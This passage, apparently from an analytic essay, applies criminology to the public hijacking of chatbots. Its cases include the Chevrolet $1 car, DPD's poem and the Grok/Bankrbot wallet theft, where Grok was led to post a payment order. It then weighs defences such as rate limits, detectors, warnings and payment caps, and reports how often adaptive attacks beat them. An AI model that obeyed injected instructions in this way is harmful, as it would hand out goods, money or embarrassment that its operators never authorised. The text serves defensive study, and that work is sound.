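If Tay learned from the messages it received, people could change what it would later say to strangers. remoteli.io's bot ran on GPT-3, which didn't learn from the messages it received, so each hijack affected only the reply to that message. Many of Tay's worst posts simply repeated what someone had just typed, so it is uncertain how much of its output came from learning, and the difference between the two bots matters less for those posts.

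If Tay's attackers really coordinated, they also fit the idea of opportunism less well. But Microsoft had an interest in describing them as coordinated, since an organised attack is less embarrassing than a crowd of bored people finding the same obvious trick. The two can look alike from outside, because hundreds of people who copy one visible trick will send similar messages at about the same time, even if they have never spoken to each other.

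### The one-dollar car

Most public bots talk to one customer at a time, with nobody else watching. Willison told Ars Technica in 2022 that prompt injection probably didn't matter much when only the user would see the result, but that the user might embarrass the company by sharing a screenshot. This happened to the Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California.

Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the affair to Chris White, a musician and software engineer who acted opportunistically. He was looking at electric cars on the dealership's site on Saturday 16 December 2023 when the chat window opened and he noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT." He wondered how general the bot was, so he asked it to write a computer program, and it did.

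White's screenshots got thousands of likes and reposts on Mastodon, a social network. Hours later someone else copied them to X, where they went viral. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* also traces part of the spread to Threads, Meta's rival to X. People who weren't shopping for a car soon followed White and got the bot to write code for the equations that describe the flow of fluids and to recommend a Ford pickup truck.

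Chris Bakke's post about buying a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 attracted more than 20 million views, according to Colombia One's *Dealership AI Chatbot Sells Car for $1* (2024). The Decoder describes Bakke as going "a step further" than Colin Fraser, who had haggled over a cheaper car and got the bot to promise a restaurant visit and a luxury weekend at a resort. Nobody has shown that Bakke had seen Fraser's chat. But once people have seen a joke, it takes a more extreme version to attract the same attention, so an audience may encourage hijackers to make more extreme requests as well as more of them.

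Fullpath, which supplied the bot, told the car site The Autopian that it recorded more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat over the weekend. The site's article, *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, quotes the company as having "thwarted every attempt." The bot's replies to White and Bakke show that some attempts succeeded, so the claim makes more sense if it refers to the dealership's private data, which Fullpath says the bot never disclosed. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused silly requests and returned to the subject of cars.

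This is the best count of imitation for any of these cases, but Fullpath didn't define an attempt. Horwitz said that people "were at it for hours", so 3,000 attempts could have come from a few hundred visitors. There is also no figure for an ordinary weekend, but Fullpath first noticed the trouble through an automatic alert about unusual traffic on the dealership's site, which suggests that traffic was normally much lower.

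Twenty million views and 3,000 attempts work out to roughly one attempt per 6,700 views. The ratio is only a guide, because many of the views came after the bot had gone and other posts also sent people to the site. But it suggests that a bot can be at risk even if very few people in an audience attack it. A trick that works once in a thousand independent tries has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000.

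Fullpath removed the bot from the Watsonville site and tightened restrictions on the bots it ran for other dealers. It also released an update that identified pranksters and banned them automatically. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, pointed out that individual dealers had chosen the tool.

People who learned of the hijack also tried it on other bots. The Autopian's reporters asked another Chevrolet dealer's bot for a new car at $1, and it refused. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes similar failed attempts on bots that sold Fords. Publishing the article rewarded Motor1's reporters even though the hijacks failed. That supports not multiplying A by p in the rule, at least for people who already have readers.

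Fullpath also learned from the crowd, ending the weekend with a record of thousands of ways people might abuse its bots. A company would normally have to pay testers to produce such a record.

### DPD's poem

On 18 January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp posted on X his conversation with DPD's support chatbot. In it, the bot wrote a poem that began "There was once a chatbot named DPD, Who was useless at providing help" and ended with everyone rejoicing when the company shut the bot down. The Guardian's *DPD AI chatbot swears, calls itself ‘useless’ and criticises delivery firm* reports that one of his posts drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. The total had reached 1.1 million by 20 January, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK parcel firm disables AI after poetic bot goes rogue* (2024).

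DPD did much the same. It said it had successfully used AI alongside human staff in its chat for years, that an error had followed a system update, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part. DPD attributed the error to the update, but Beauchamp had also encouraged the bot to swear and asked for the poem. Both explanations can be right, since an update that weakened the bot's restrictions would have made his requests more likely to succeed.

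Nobody recorded how many people copied the DPD customer. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* reports that word spread on X after details emerged of how to abuse the fault, and his screenshots included the messages he had typed. People could therefore see how to do it, but DPD may have switched the bot off before many of them could try.

The case is better evidence that an audience rewards hijacking than that it teaches it, but even the evidence of reward is limited. Attention can explain a hijack only if the hijacker expected it. Beauchamp had come about a parcel, and he may have thought of posting the result only when he saw how funny it was. The million views came later, so they couldn't have caused what he did, but they could affect the next annoyed customer, who now knows how much attention a rude chatbot can get on X.

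Publicity also shortens a hijack. Fullpath noticed the Watsonville attacks about a day after White's first screenshots, and remoteli.io's bot may have lasted only hours after the first hijack. The Instagram thieves shared their method only in Telegram channels, and Meta took about two months to notice. People who want an audience have to show their methods where the operator can also see them, so the methods spread quickly but soon stop working. Thieves can teach one another without alerting the operator, as long as they keep the method among themselves.

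### The McDonald's clips

An audience can't check a screenshot of a private chat the way it can check a public reply. Anyone who doubted the replies from remoteli.io's bot could look at its account. Bakke's followers had only his screenshot, and The Autopian said it couldn't prove the Chevrolet screenshots were genuine, because the bots had mostly stopped following such instructions by the time it tested them. Fullpath's logs and Horwitz's remarks later supported the story.

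Around the start of April 2026, clips spread that seemed to show a McDonald's support bot named Grimace writing working computer code, then asking whether the user wanted McNuggets or a burger. The clips reportedly drew 1.6 million views. V8 Global recalls that one version had a caption urging people to stop paying for Claude because "McDonald’s AI is FREE." Fast Company magazine looked into the story and, according to V8 Global's account of its article, McDonald's investigated internally and found no evidence that the exploit had happened, and the screenshots and videos were believed to be fabricated.

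V8 Global goes further and calls the story untrue. The story probably was fabricated, but the evidence doesn't quite prove it. McDonald's had good reason to deny the exploit, and it could have failed to find one that happened. But the company could search its own records, while the people who spread the clips offered no other evidence.

Some people still believed the story months later. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), an article for the AI security company NeuralTrust, presents the exploit as fact and as a sign of industry-wide risk. The article is dated 1 April and marked as updated in October. A company that sells protection for bots has little incentive to doubt a good example of an unprotected one, so a fake can be useful to people who didn't make it.

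The rule for deciding whether to try looks different for someone who fakes a hijack. If b is the chance that the audience believes the fake, and f is the work of making it, the faker goes ahead when

b·A − f > 0

Leaving aside the small risk of a penalty, the payoff from faking an image of a hijacked bot doesn't depend on p, the chance of hijacking the real one. An operator who reduces p from 10 per cent to zero therefore doesn't change the faker's decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attention is worth $10, that the audience is doubtful enough to make b, the chance that the fake is believed, 50 per cent, and that a convincing image takes $1 worth of effort. The fake is then worth $4 on average (half of $10, minus $1), however secure McDonald's bot is and even if McDonald's has no bot.

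The last possibility is realistic. Fact Crescendo's *McDonald’s Is Not Testing a $1 Surcharge for Drive-Thru Orders* (2026) examined a fabricated image from June that had nothing to do with a chatbot but spread through social media in the same way. McDonald's denied it, and the fact-checkers found strong evidence that someone had digitally made or altered it. They had already debunked several other false stories about the chain, which probably attracts these fakes because nearly everyone knows it.

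Fakes can therefore still embarrass the operator of a secure bot, but security protects the operator's money, computing and customer data, which fakes don't affect. V8 Global says the McDonald's story spread because readers already suspected companies of releasing bots without testing them properly. Each genuine hijack makes the next fake easier to believe, which raises b.

Fakes can also lead to real attempts, since viewers who believe one may try the trick themselves. Gizmodo reported that ChipotlAI Max grew out of viral posts. At least one image of Chipotle's bot circulating at the time may have been fake. A copycat can succeed even if the first example was fake, as long as the bot has the weakness.

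### Website defacement and its archives

Computer criminals were collecting public proof of their break-ins long before chatbots. In website defacement, an intruder replaces a site's page with a message or picture, often including the intruder's nickname. The operator can usually restore the page quickly, so defacers report their work to public archives. Zone-H, the best known, stores a copy of the altered page and credits it to the nickname, and the copy stays public after the site is repaired.

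In 2019, the criminologists Jordan Howell, George Burruss, David Maimon and Shradha Sahani applied routine activity theory to website defacement, paying particular attention to how hackers themselves value a target. That emphasis helps explain publicity seekers, because a page with no resale value and no secrets is still worth something to an intruder who wants to be seen on it. So is a support chat that can't issue refunds or reveal customer data.

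A screenshot on X preserves a hijacked bot's output after the operator takes the bot down, much as an archive preserves a defaced web page after the site is restored. DPD could switch off its bot but had no control over the copies of the poem. An operator therefore gains less from deleting a bot's replies once someone has copied them.

Staff at the archive Zone-H check submissions for fraud, so a defacer who wants credit there has to break into a site. X has no such requirement, and a post can get attention before anybody has asked the company whether the chat took place. If hijackers had to submit their chats to a moderator with access to the operator's logs, the McDonald's clips would have received no credit. But the remaining hijackers would have a stronger reason to attack real bots, and a trusted archive would give them a list of what worked.

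Defacement archives, like the record of bot hijackings, mostly cover intruders who wanted credit. Researchers can use the archives to compare targets, dates and stated motives, but not to estimate what share of intruders care about an audience or how many would not have intruded without one.

### Reward, teaching and plain news

A rise in hijacking after a viral post doesn't prove that the new hijackers wanted attention, because the post also publicizes a weakness. People who want free computing will exploit that weakness even if they never intend to show anyone the result. The Autopian suggested that some of the Watsonville visitors were after free access to ChatGPT.

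The remoteli.io case does not clearly show whether news of a weakness or the spectacle of others exploiting it drew the crowd. Prompt injection was public knowledge by 12 September, but the crowd arrived on 15 September, once people could see others succeeding against a named bot. The delay could mean that the spectacle made the difference, but Willison also dates the bot's release to 15 September, and if he is right, nobody could have attacked it earlier. Ars Technica describes how the bot "would normally" respond to people, which suggests that it had been running for a while, but that is weak evidence for a theory of motivation. Even if the bot is older, the first successful hijack was news as well as spectacle, because it told people which bot was vulnerable.

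To separate the effects, an operator could set up a test bot with a harmless weakness and randomly divide visitors into four groups. Two groups would see a plain notice with the wording of a trick that works, and the other two would not. In each pair, one group would get the bot's replies in a public thread and the other in a private window that blocks sharing as far as possible. The table gives invented results, in hijacking attempts per 1,000 visitors.

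| | Private replies | Public replies |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of the trick | 2 | 4 |
| Notice of the trick | 10 | 30 |

In these figures, the notice adds 8 attempts when replies are private, which is the effect of news alone because these visitors can expect little or no audience. Public replies add 2 attempts when nobody has received the notice. If the effects were additive, the last group would make 2 + 8 + 2 = 12 attempts. It makes 30, and the other 18 come from the combination, because people who know a trick are much more inclined to use it when others will see. An operator with results like these could prevent most attempts by either removing the notice or making replies private. If the last group had made only 12 attempts, the notice would be the main problem, and private replies would help little.

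The public thread would have to hide other visitors' messages during the experiment. Otherwise visitors would learn tricks from one another, and the comparison would again mix the effect of learning with the effect of audience reward. To measure learning separately, the operator could later show some visitors earlier hijacks and check whether they reuse the wording.

Fullpath could get a rougher answer from its existing logs. It could compare the times of its 3,000 attempts with the times of White's, Fraser's and Bakke's posts, and check how many visitors reused wording from the screenshots. It could also look at what people did after a success. Someone who wanted free computing would probably keep asking for code, while someone who wanted a screenshot would be more likely to stop once the bot had said something funny. Fullpath could also look at attempts after the fix. People who want free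 computing should lose interest once they know that a trick no longer works, but those who can get a laugh out of a refusal may keep trying.

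## Design changes that raise the attacker's effort and risk

After the Watsonville weekend, Fullpath tightened the restrictions on its bots, which lowered p, the chance that an attempt works. It also banned pranksters automatically, which raised q·S, the sanction a hijacker can expect. An operator can also raise c, the time and trouble an attempt takes. Most of these measures inconvenience honest customers too. Customers usually far outnumber hijackers, so a small nuisance for each customer can hurt the operator more than the hijacking does.

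### Login

An operator can require visitors to log in before they chat. This raises c for strangers, who have to create an account, but hardly affects customers who are already logged in. Chris White would have had to register before finding out whether the dealership's bot could write a program. A login also raises q, because it ties the chat to an account that the operator can limit or suspend.

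Requiring a login mainly stops people who had little to gain. A shopper who expected a net gain of $3.50 from asking for an absurd discount still expects $2.50 if logging in takes $1 worth of effort. A login also doesn't stop customers who need the service. Ashley Beauchamp had a parcel to trace, so he would probably have logged in to DPD's chat and become just as annoyed.

Requiring a login makes it harder for honest visitors to get help if they want to ask something before buying or, like the people Meta's assistant was meant to help, have lost access to their accounts. Some will leave without asking. Ife and colleagues place passwords and other identity checks under the criminological headings "target hardening" and "access control", but they did not measure their effect. Nobody seems to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 that compares hijacking attempts on the same bot with and without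 a login.

### Limits on messages

Limiting how many messages each visitor can send makes persistence less effective. If each try has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a visitor who can send 200 messages has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while one who can send only 10 has a chance of about 10 per cent. The limit does nothing against a crowd whose members each try once, but it does help against people who want free computing. If an answer from an expensive model is worth 3.6 cents, a limit of 20 answers a day caps the daily reward at 72 cents, which hardly justifies writing software like ChipotlAI Max.

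A usage limit has to apply to each visitor separately, because one heavy user can exhaust a limit that everyone shares. Without a login, the operator can recognise visitors only roughly, by their browser or internet address, and people can change both.

Operators can also count only the messages that look like attacks, and end the conversation after a few of them. The best evidence for this comes from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a bot into revealing a password. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised version that their company, the AI security firm Lakera, ran for five weeks in October and November 2024. It collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The software randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of bot, and shuffled the order of three of the defences.

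The researchers then used the recorded games to simulate cutting players off after a set number of flagged messages. They considered only the attacks that had slipped past every defence. With all the defences combined and a limit of three flags, the bot would have stopped 75 per cent of these attacks, because many players had set off the defences with earlier tries. But players who actually faced such a limit might have typed more carefully or started again in a new session.

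The number of flags a defence allows before ending a chat strongly affects honest users. In an invented example, a defence wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest messages at random, and each customer sends ten messages. Ending the chat at the first flag would cut off 18 per cent of customers, while ending it at the third would cut off fewer than one in a thousand. Real false alarms are less random, because someone who asks an IT helpdesk about passwords may set off the defence with every message. Pfister and colleagues had no real conversations to check this on, and built their honest sessions from unrelated single messages.

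### A price per message

Charging for each message raises c directly. In the best-known example, the makers of Freysa, a bot that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, invited the public to persuade it to hand over the money, which it had been instructed never to do. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, dates the release to 22 November 2024. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 per cent more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500. The pot received 70 per cent of the fees. After 482 attempts by 195 players, someone known as p0pular.eth won $47,316.05.

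The sources agree on the number of attempts and players but differ slightly on the dollar amounts. Willison gives the last fee as $444.36 and values the prize at around $45,000, while The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the fee as $449.22. Under the published formula, the 482nd message would have cost about $420. These differences probably arise because players paid in ether, a cryptocurrency whose dollar price varies. The formula also implies total fees of about $53,000, and 70 per cent of that is only $37,000. The rest of the pot presumably came from the organisers or from a rise in the price of ether.

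If each message costs f and has the same chance p of working, a player needs 1/p messages on average, so the expected cost of a success is

f / p

One success in 482 attempts suggests a p of about 0.2 per cent. At the opening fee of $10, a success would then cost $4,820 on average. At the final fee of $444, it would cost about $214,000, more than four times the prize. The last message was worth buying for the money alone only if its sender thought it had at least a 0.94 per cent chance of success (444/47,316), four or five times the average.

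That estimate of p is very rough. If p was constant, any value from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 130 is reasonably compatible with a first success on the 482nd try. It probably wasn't constant, because some players prepared better than others. Willison points out that Freysa's instructions and source code were public, so a careful player could have rehearsed on a private copy and paid only for the computing. A high price per message therefore discourages casual tries more than prepared ones, which is encouraging for a shop that mostly attracts casual hijackers.

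Freysa is a poor model for a shop in other respects. The organisers invited the attacks, so players risked no sanction and had no scruples to overcome, and the contest attracted people who enjoy such attacks. The fees also added to the prize, so each payment that raised c for the next player also raised R. Most importantly, nobody came to Freysa with an honest question. The contest gives some idea of how often motivated people succeed against a firm instruction, but it doesn't show how many shoppers would try or how many customers a fee would drive away.

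A shop could end hijacking for free computing by charging a very small fee, since nobody will hijack a bot for answers that the model's developer sells for less. Stopping people who hijack bots as a joke would take a much larger fee. The shopper who expects to come out $3.50 ahead will pay any fee below that, and if one conversation in 200 is a hijacking attempt, the shop would be charging 199 honest customers to deter one hijacker. Customers would more easily accept a deposit credited toward their next order, but it would still put off people who are only browsing. A card payment also identifies the payer, which raises q. X's paywall for Grok images has the same side effect.

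### A narrow topic

The operator can limit the topics the bot will discuss with visitors. Training alone won't make the bot refuse a request for help with algebra, because the request breaks no instruction unless the operator has written one. A topic rule lowers p for every off-topic request, and it can make a large difference even against skilled attackers, as the ban on programming did in Kaya and colleagues' tests with forged messages.

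However, models don't follow such rules reliably. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests, in several languages and subject areas, whether a bot with a narrow job accepts the questions that belong to it and refuses the rest, and even the strongest models fell far short of reliability. Short additions to the prompt that steered the model back to the user's question or the operator's instructions substantially improved its refusals without retraining, and an operator can add them in minutes.

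The Gandalf experiment also suggests that limiting a bot to particular topics makes it harder to beat. On GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels against a general assistant and 1.37 against the narrow bot. On GPT-4o-mini the average fell from 1.50 to 1.12, and on the older GPT-3.5 only from 1.95 to 1.81. Among players who reached the hardest level, however, 6.4 per cent beat the narrow bot and 2.9 per cent beat the general one. This may only be because the narrow bot's earlier levels had already eliminated the weaker players. All of the players were trying to extract a password, and Pfister and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other uses.

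Topic rules keep honest customers from getting some good answers. A shoe shop's bot that avoids medical subjects may refuse to tell a runner which shoes suit a sore heel. Other damage can be harder to notice. Pfister and colleagues sent ordinary requests to bots with and without defensive instructions and found that long instructions made the answers noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when the bot refused nothing. Length is a crude measure of quality, and customers may not mind a shorter answer, but an operator who counts only refusals will miss the change.

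### Trained models and separate detectors

Developers can train a model on examples of injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them. Operators can also add a detector, a separate program that blocks incoming messages or outgoing answers that look like part of an attack. Both defences lower p, and their makers usually report excellent results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results mean little because most developers test their defences on a fixed list of old attacks.

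The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sends a message, observes how the defence responds, changes the message and tries again. They automated this process in several ways and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks, and a trained model called MetaSecAlign had let through 2 per cent. The table shows how often automated adaptive attacks got past these and some of the other defences.

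| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off or repeat the trusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ, Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate program | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate program | 71% |
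| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

In a selected set of cases, the fixed attacks never worked, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

These figures come from tests with attackers of a kind that a shop will seldom face. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in attacks on a detector, access to its suspicion score for each message. They state that they tested whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The difficulty matters more for routine activity theory, because a defence that can be broken by a day of automated search may still stop a bored customer who gives up after three messages. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks",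 but they don't estimate how many.

Making a bot harder to hijack protects it only until a successful attacker posts a message that others can copy. A defence that only a specialist can break therefore helps most when the operator watches for published tricks.

The models in these tests are also more than a year old. Late 2026 models resist attacks much better, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than old ones, as the results for Claude Fable 5.1 showed.

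Honest users would notice little difference with a trained model, apart from any extra refusals, though the operator may pay more for a newer one. Detectors are more of a nuisance, because they also flag innocent messages. As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of hijacking attempts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations. In a month with 19,900 honest conversations and 100 attempts, it would flag 199 customers and 90 hijackers. This is tolerable if the bot only asks flagged visitors to rephrase, but if it bans them, the shop would expel more than two customers for every hijacker. Nasr and colleagues found that the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and that many successful attacks looked so ordinary that a detector could catch them only by flagging far more innocent text.

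Using several defences together helps if they fail on different messages. When Pfister and colleagues sent the same attacks to three defences, only 14.5 per cent of the attacks failed against all three, and each defence caught some that the other two missed. A bot that refuses whenever any of the three flags a message is much harder to beat, but it also refuses every harmless message that any of them flags by mistake. Combining defences also doesn't stop an attacker who keeps adapting. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones.

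### Named accounts, suspensions and legal notices

The risk term in the rule is q·S, and q is close to zero for most people who hijack bots. In the discount example, doubling the sanction made little difference. If the shopper thought the chance of losing the $50 account was one in ten, the expected loss would rise to $5 and the attempt would be worth −$1. Smith (2017), in *Who Are You?*, a thesis on people who break into computers, cites supporting research on drunk driving and digital piracy, in which the certainty of punishment was more consistently related to people's intentions than its severity was.

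Named accounts increase q, but they deter only hijackers who know this. If a shop quietly suspends accounts afterwards, it deters only the people it has suspended and whoever they tell. Suspension also hurts regular customers most and barely affects someone with a new account, so mistaken suspensions do the most harm to the people the shop most wants to keep.

A legal notice is meant to raise the reader's estimate of S, and sometimes of q. It didn't deter Rob Dezendorf, who told Gizmodo that ChipotlAI Max was illegal. He had advertised the risk of a lawsuit on the project page as part of the joke.

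Police forces have tested legal warnings on a larger scale. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. A DDoS attack floods a website or game server with traffic until it stops responding, and many people who launch or buy one are young gamers with little technical skill. The police bought search advertisements warning such people that the attacks are illegal or spoil the game for others.

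The researchers used more than two million recorded attacks to compare the six countries with six similar countries that ran no campaign. The effects were mixed, and the researchers concluded that the campaigns had not clearly reduced attacks in the short term. An earlier British campaign had looked more successful, because rising demand for attacks levelled off for seven or eight months. Both results are hard to interpret. The European study counted attacks by the country of the target, but in one sample only 48 per cent of attacks on the Netherlands came from within the country, which means many attackers could never have seen a Dutch advertisement.

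The advertisements may also have come too early. Situational prevention is meant to work immediately before the act, but someone looking up how these attacks work may see the warning weeks before launching one. A notice above a chat box is much better timed, because people see it when they are about to type.

### Warning banners on attacked computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on warnings. The researchers set up computers solely to be attacked. After an intruder got in, some of the computers displayed a warning banner and the others did not. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, then with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions.

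The banner significantly shortened intrusions, but it didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. On repeated intrusions, the effect was weaker for computers with fast connections, which would be more useful to an intruder. Criminologists call this pattern restrictive deterrence, in which the offender still offends but does less or takes more care. For a bot, the equivalent would be a hijacker who still tries but gives up after fewer messages. This could save an operator some computing, but it wouldn't prevent a joke that takes only one message.

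Follow-up studies weakened the finding. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) found that a surveillance banner made intruders less likely to type commands, but only during longer first intrusions, which they described as modest support for deterrence. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, reports that in a 2017 experiment by Alexander Testa, Maimon and others, the banner did not deter intruders, especially those who had gained administrator access.

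Smith tested a more personal warning on half of 249 computers at an Israeli university. Intruders saw the question "who are you?", followed by a notice that the university was tracking them, a display of their recent activity and a request to disconnect. Over seven months and about 60,000 intrusions, most of the expected differences between computers with and without the warning did not appear. Hardly any of the intruders did anything, and each command that Smith studied appeared in fewer than 33 of every 10,000 sessions. All the traffic came from just 1,429 internet addresses, an average of 42 visits each. People would be unlikely to behave this way, which suggests that the intruders were automated programs.

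Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, concluded that the whole line of earlier research on warnings had drawn wrong conclusions and given wrong policy advice. Two studies, each a year long, found that warnings had no deterrent effect and that there were orders of magnitude fewer human intruders than earlier researchers had assumed. Vetterl invited the few humans to take part in a survey, and none agreed.

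Vetterl's criticism weakens the case for warnings but doesn't prove that people ignore them. A banner can't frighten a program that guesses passwords, so an experiment in which nearly all the intruders are programs provides very little evidence about people, whatever the result. The shorter intrusions in 2014 may have come from a few nervous humans, or from scripts that the unexpected text interrupted.

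Experiments with warning banners are still among the most rigorous tests available of situational measures against cybercrime. The Dutch crime research institute NSCR reviewed such measures and accepted only studies that measured offending before and after a change and had a comparable control group. NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021) reports that only the warning banner experiments qualified.

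### People who see nothing wrong

A notice against "unauthorised access" will not seem to apply to a person who asks a support chat for a rude poem, because the company offers the chat to everyone. Someone who breaks into a university's computer, by contrast, knows that nobody invited them. Smith cites research in which even self-identified hackers did not consider themselves criminals, and other work suggesting that some hackers enjoy the challenge of avoiding detection. A threat may encourage those who enjoy that challenge.

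Some kinds of notice may still work. Cornish and Clarke's grid separates measures that raise risk from measures that remove excuses, and a banner can do either. A notice can correct people who wrongly think that a bot's answers cost nobody anything. In the relevant experiment in the NSCR review, which studied ordinary internet users rather than hackers, a warning halved visits to a website that offered barely legal pornography. Those visitors were doing something close to illegal, they saw the message before they acted, and most of them were presumably human rather than automated.

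Even this comparison has a serious weakness. People who look for barely legal pornography usually want nobody to find out, so a warning that somebody may be watching threatens them with embarrassment. But those who hijack bots for amusement want others to see what they did. A stern notice does them no harm and may even make the screenshot funnier, because the bot is misbehaving directly beneath a legal threat.

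Warnings are therefore most likely to influence people who have a reason to stay unnoticed, such as a customer thinking of inventing a story to get a refund. A line above the chat box saying that the company keeps the conversation with the customer's order would raise q for that person and cost the company almost nothing. The statement would have to be true, and it would lead some honest customers to hold back details the company needs to help them.

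## Design changes that lower the reward

Operators use logins, filters and warnings to stop hijackers from getting a bot to comply. They can also limit what hijackers gain if it does. This lowers R, the material reward in the rule for deciding whether to try, and it helps even if p, the chance of success, stays the same. A bot that can't give away anything of value is of little use to a thief, even if it is easy to fool.

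The other defences all leave some risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Defences have improved since then. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a July 2026 test of Anthropic's coding assistant in which all 720 attempts to plant instructions failed. But even if those attempts were independent, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, and at that rate some attempts by a large crowd could succeed.

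OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares a support bot to a human support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so software limits how much each customer can get. OpenAI recommends working out which controls a human in the same job would have and applying them to the bot.

### Grok's wallet and Bankrbot

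On 4 May 2026, an attacker used one public bot to get money out of another. Grok, xAI's language model, answers people who mention it on X. Bankrbot, another account on X, creates and sends cryptocurrency tokens when people ask it to in ordinary posts. Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok had interacted with Bankrbot the year before, so it had a wallet, although nobody at xAI administered it.

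Before the theft, a membership token in Grok's wallet unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent this token as a gift, while CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports only that the attacker had found it in the wallet beforehand. The attacker then got Grok to write a public reply containing a payment order addressed to Bankrbot. Because the reply came from Grok's account, Bankrbot accepted it as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address.

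Nobody had stolen a password or a key. Grok's reply did harm only because other software treated it as an order, and apparently nothing checked the recipient or the amount before the payment went out.

Reports agree on the number of tokens but not on their value. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives $200,000. The recipient soon sold the tokens. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that 80 per cent of the funds had come back and that DRB holders would discuss the rest, worth $30,000 to $40,000 by those estimates. A group of DRB holders called the transfer theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details. If so, q, the chance of being identified, was higher than the attacker thought. Bankr couldn't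 simply reverse the payment, so recovery depended on his cooperation.

In an earlier episode that involved no theft, users asked Grok in March 2025 to suggest names for new tokens, and Bankrbot treated the suggestions as orders and created 17 tokens, including DRB, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) found no evidence of harm and treats the episode as a sign of the AI's new autonomy, though "autonomy" seems the wrong word because people kept asking Grok for the names. Trading fees from the tokens brought Grok's wallet more than half a million dollars, which made it a valuable target.

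More than a year before the theft, Bankr's founder told The Block that Bankrbot would no longer respond to Grok, because Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". The founder later said that a rewrite of Bankr's software had left this block out. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this, but Bankrbot could hardly have obeyed Grok's reply if the block had still been working.

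In both years, someone unlocked new powers for Grok's wallet by sending something to it. In 2025 the wallet held too few of Bankr's tokens to create DRB, so a member of the Bankr community sent it the rest. This meant a stranger could expand what a bot was allowed to do without asking anyone responsible for it. Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok and added a switch that stops an account's wallet from acting on replies on X. The switch is optional, so it protects only accounts whose owners know about it.

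### Authority, recipients and caps

The simplest way to protect a wallet like Grok's is to give the bot no authority to send money. Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode, according to CryptoSlate. A shop can do the same by letting its bot explain the refund policy and leaving refunds to staff. Thieves then gain nothing by persuading the bot, but every customer with a valid claim has to wait for a person.

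If the bot needs to send money, code outside the model can check each payment against a list of approved recipients. The attacker's address would have failed such a check, whatever Grok had written. The list is inconvenient for a service whose customers often pay new people. Restricting recipients is much less inconvenient for a shop, which can send each refund back to the card that paid for the order, so that a thief who never bought anything can't collect one.

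A fixed cap limits how much money a hijacker can get from the bot. The check belongs in the payment system, where the model's answer can't change it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. Pricing software with a minimum price would likewise reject an order for a $1 car, whatever the Chevrolet dealership's bot agreed to.

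OpenAI's guide also proposes working out the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing a bot can do before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision. For a bot that can refund $20 at a time with no other limit, this is much more than $20, because the bot can keep paying until someone notices. A spending cap can also miss harms that have little to do with the amount. In one of the guide's examples, a bot that processes invoices renews a software subscription. The supplier and price are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

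### A $20 refund under the decision rule

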